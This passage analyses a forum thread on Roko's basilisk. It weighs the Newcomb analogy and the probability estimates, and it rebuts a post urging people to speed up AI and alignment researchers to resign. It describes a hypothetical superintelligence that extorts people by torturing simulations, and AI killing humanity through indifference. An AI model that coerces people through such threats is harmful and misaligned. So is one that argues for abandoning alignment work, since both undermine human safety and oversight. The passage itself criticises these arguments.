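The two predictors also have different interests. Newcomb's predictor only has to match the player's choice, and it loses nothing by being accurate. The human in the basilisk makes her prediction and then decides how to respond. She can predict that the AI will punish her and still refuse, which would be like a predictor that expects the player to take one box and leaves it empty anyway. If the AI expects her to refuse anyway, it has no reason to punish her.

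One participant couldn't accept the chain of influence or give it any weight in deciding what to do. As the participant described it, an AI controls a simulated person and thinks that this influences a real person in the distant past, who might then create another AI in a separate timeline. This is more an expression of disbelief than an argument, but it shows how many steps would have to be true.

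### Guesses about the odds

Horosphere thought that a person's conduct changes her chance of punishment by more than 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 100. The participant who estimated 1 in 10 billion listed five conditions that would all have to be met. Enough of the person's brain state would have to survive. The AI would have to decide to simulate her, decide to torture her in particular, and have some motive, such as anger, for hurting someone who can no longer affect anything. There would also have to be no other powerful being that could stop the AI or had a better use for the resources.

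The participant gave no separate probabilities, but the combined probability is very sensitive to them. If each condition has a 1% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance of all five is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. At 25% each, it is about 1 in 1,000, and at 40%, about 1 in 100. Two people could therefore differ by a factor of 100 million because one considers each step very unlikely (1%) and the other considers it slightly unlikely (40%).

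Horosphere also rejected some of the conditions, arguing that an approximate simulation might be enough and that the AI wouldn't need to be angry if it had a logical reason to follow through. The objection about anger is fair, since the basilisk was never supposed to act out of spite. But that condition has to be replaced with another, that her conduct depended on the AI's policy. Nobody in the thread could measure any of these probabilities, so both totals are guesses.

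### Whether fear is a reason to speed up AI

The post ends by arguing that a rational person who had already thought deeply about the basilisk would choose to speed up AI progress. It says that no counterargument is decisive, and that a person who ignored even a 0.1% chance of torture would regret it if the torture came. It suggests that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, might consider resigning. Horosphere wrote in a comment that, because of the basilisk, they would not contribute to alignment even if they could.

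This conclusion does not follow from a 0.1% chance of torture. If she faces that chance whether or not she helps, helping doesn't protect her, however terrible the torture would be. She needs a reason to think that helping makes it less likely. A commenter under the post complained that it focused on how bad the outcome would be at the expense of how probable it was. More specifically, the post never shows how much helping would change the probability.

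If a punishment is severe enough, even a very small reduction in the risk of it can justify a sacrifice, so Horosphere is entitled to ask for strong evidence that there is no such reduction. Horosphere goes further and puts the burden of proof on those who say that the AI won't torture anyone, because so much is at stake. High stakes are a good reason to examine the question carefully, but they don't show that obeying is safer than refusing. Obeying could also make things worse, since a reputation for giving in attracts threats, and Horosphere concedes that reacting to the basilisk might validate the logic behind it.

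The AI might not even want people to hurry. In the thread, Horosphere thought a superintelligence would more likely want to maximise its probability of existing than to exist sooner, and a slower, more careful project might do that better. In a later comment, Horosphere suggested that it might prefer people to make it less peculiar to Earth, so that it would resemble the superintelligences of other civilisations. Someone who obeyed one of these wishes could easily frustrate another. Speeding up AI in general also brings forward both lenient and punishing AIs, without specifically helping the one she hopes to appease.

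Another participant tried to restate the fear without acausal reasoning. In this version, people might help to build a punishing AI because they expect others to build it and don't want to be among those who refused. This would be a worrying but ordinary coordination problem between humans. But as the participant noted, it arises only if people have already settled on building that kind of AI, which they have no reason to do. Horosphere answered that nobody would need to build one deliberately, because a superintelligence might decide to extort people for its own reasons. That answer still depends on whether a superintelligence would gain anything from extortion.

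The participant worried more that people might build AIs that kill everyone, including their builders. Horosphere agreed that, without the basilisk, an AI would be more likely to kill people through indifference than to torture them. Speeding up AI development leaves less time to prevent that, and such an AI would not spare anyone for helping to build it.
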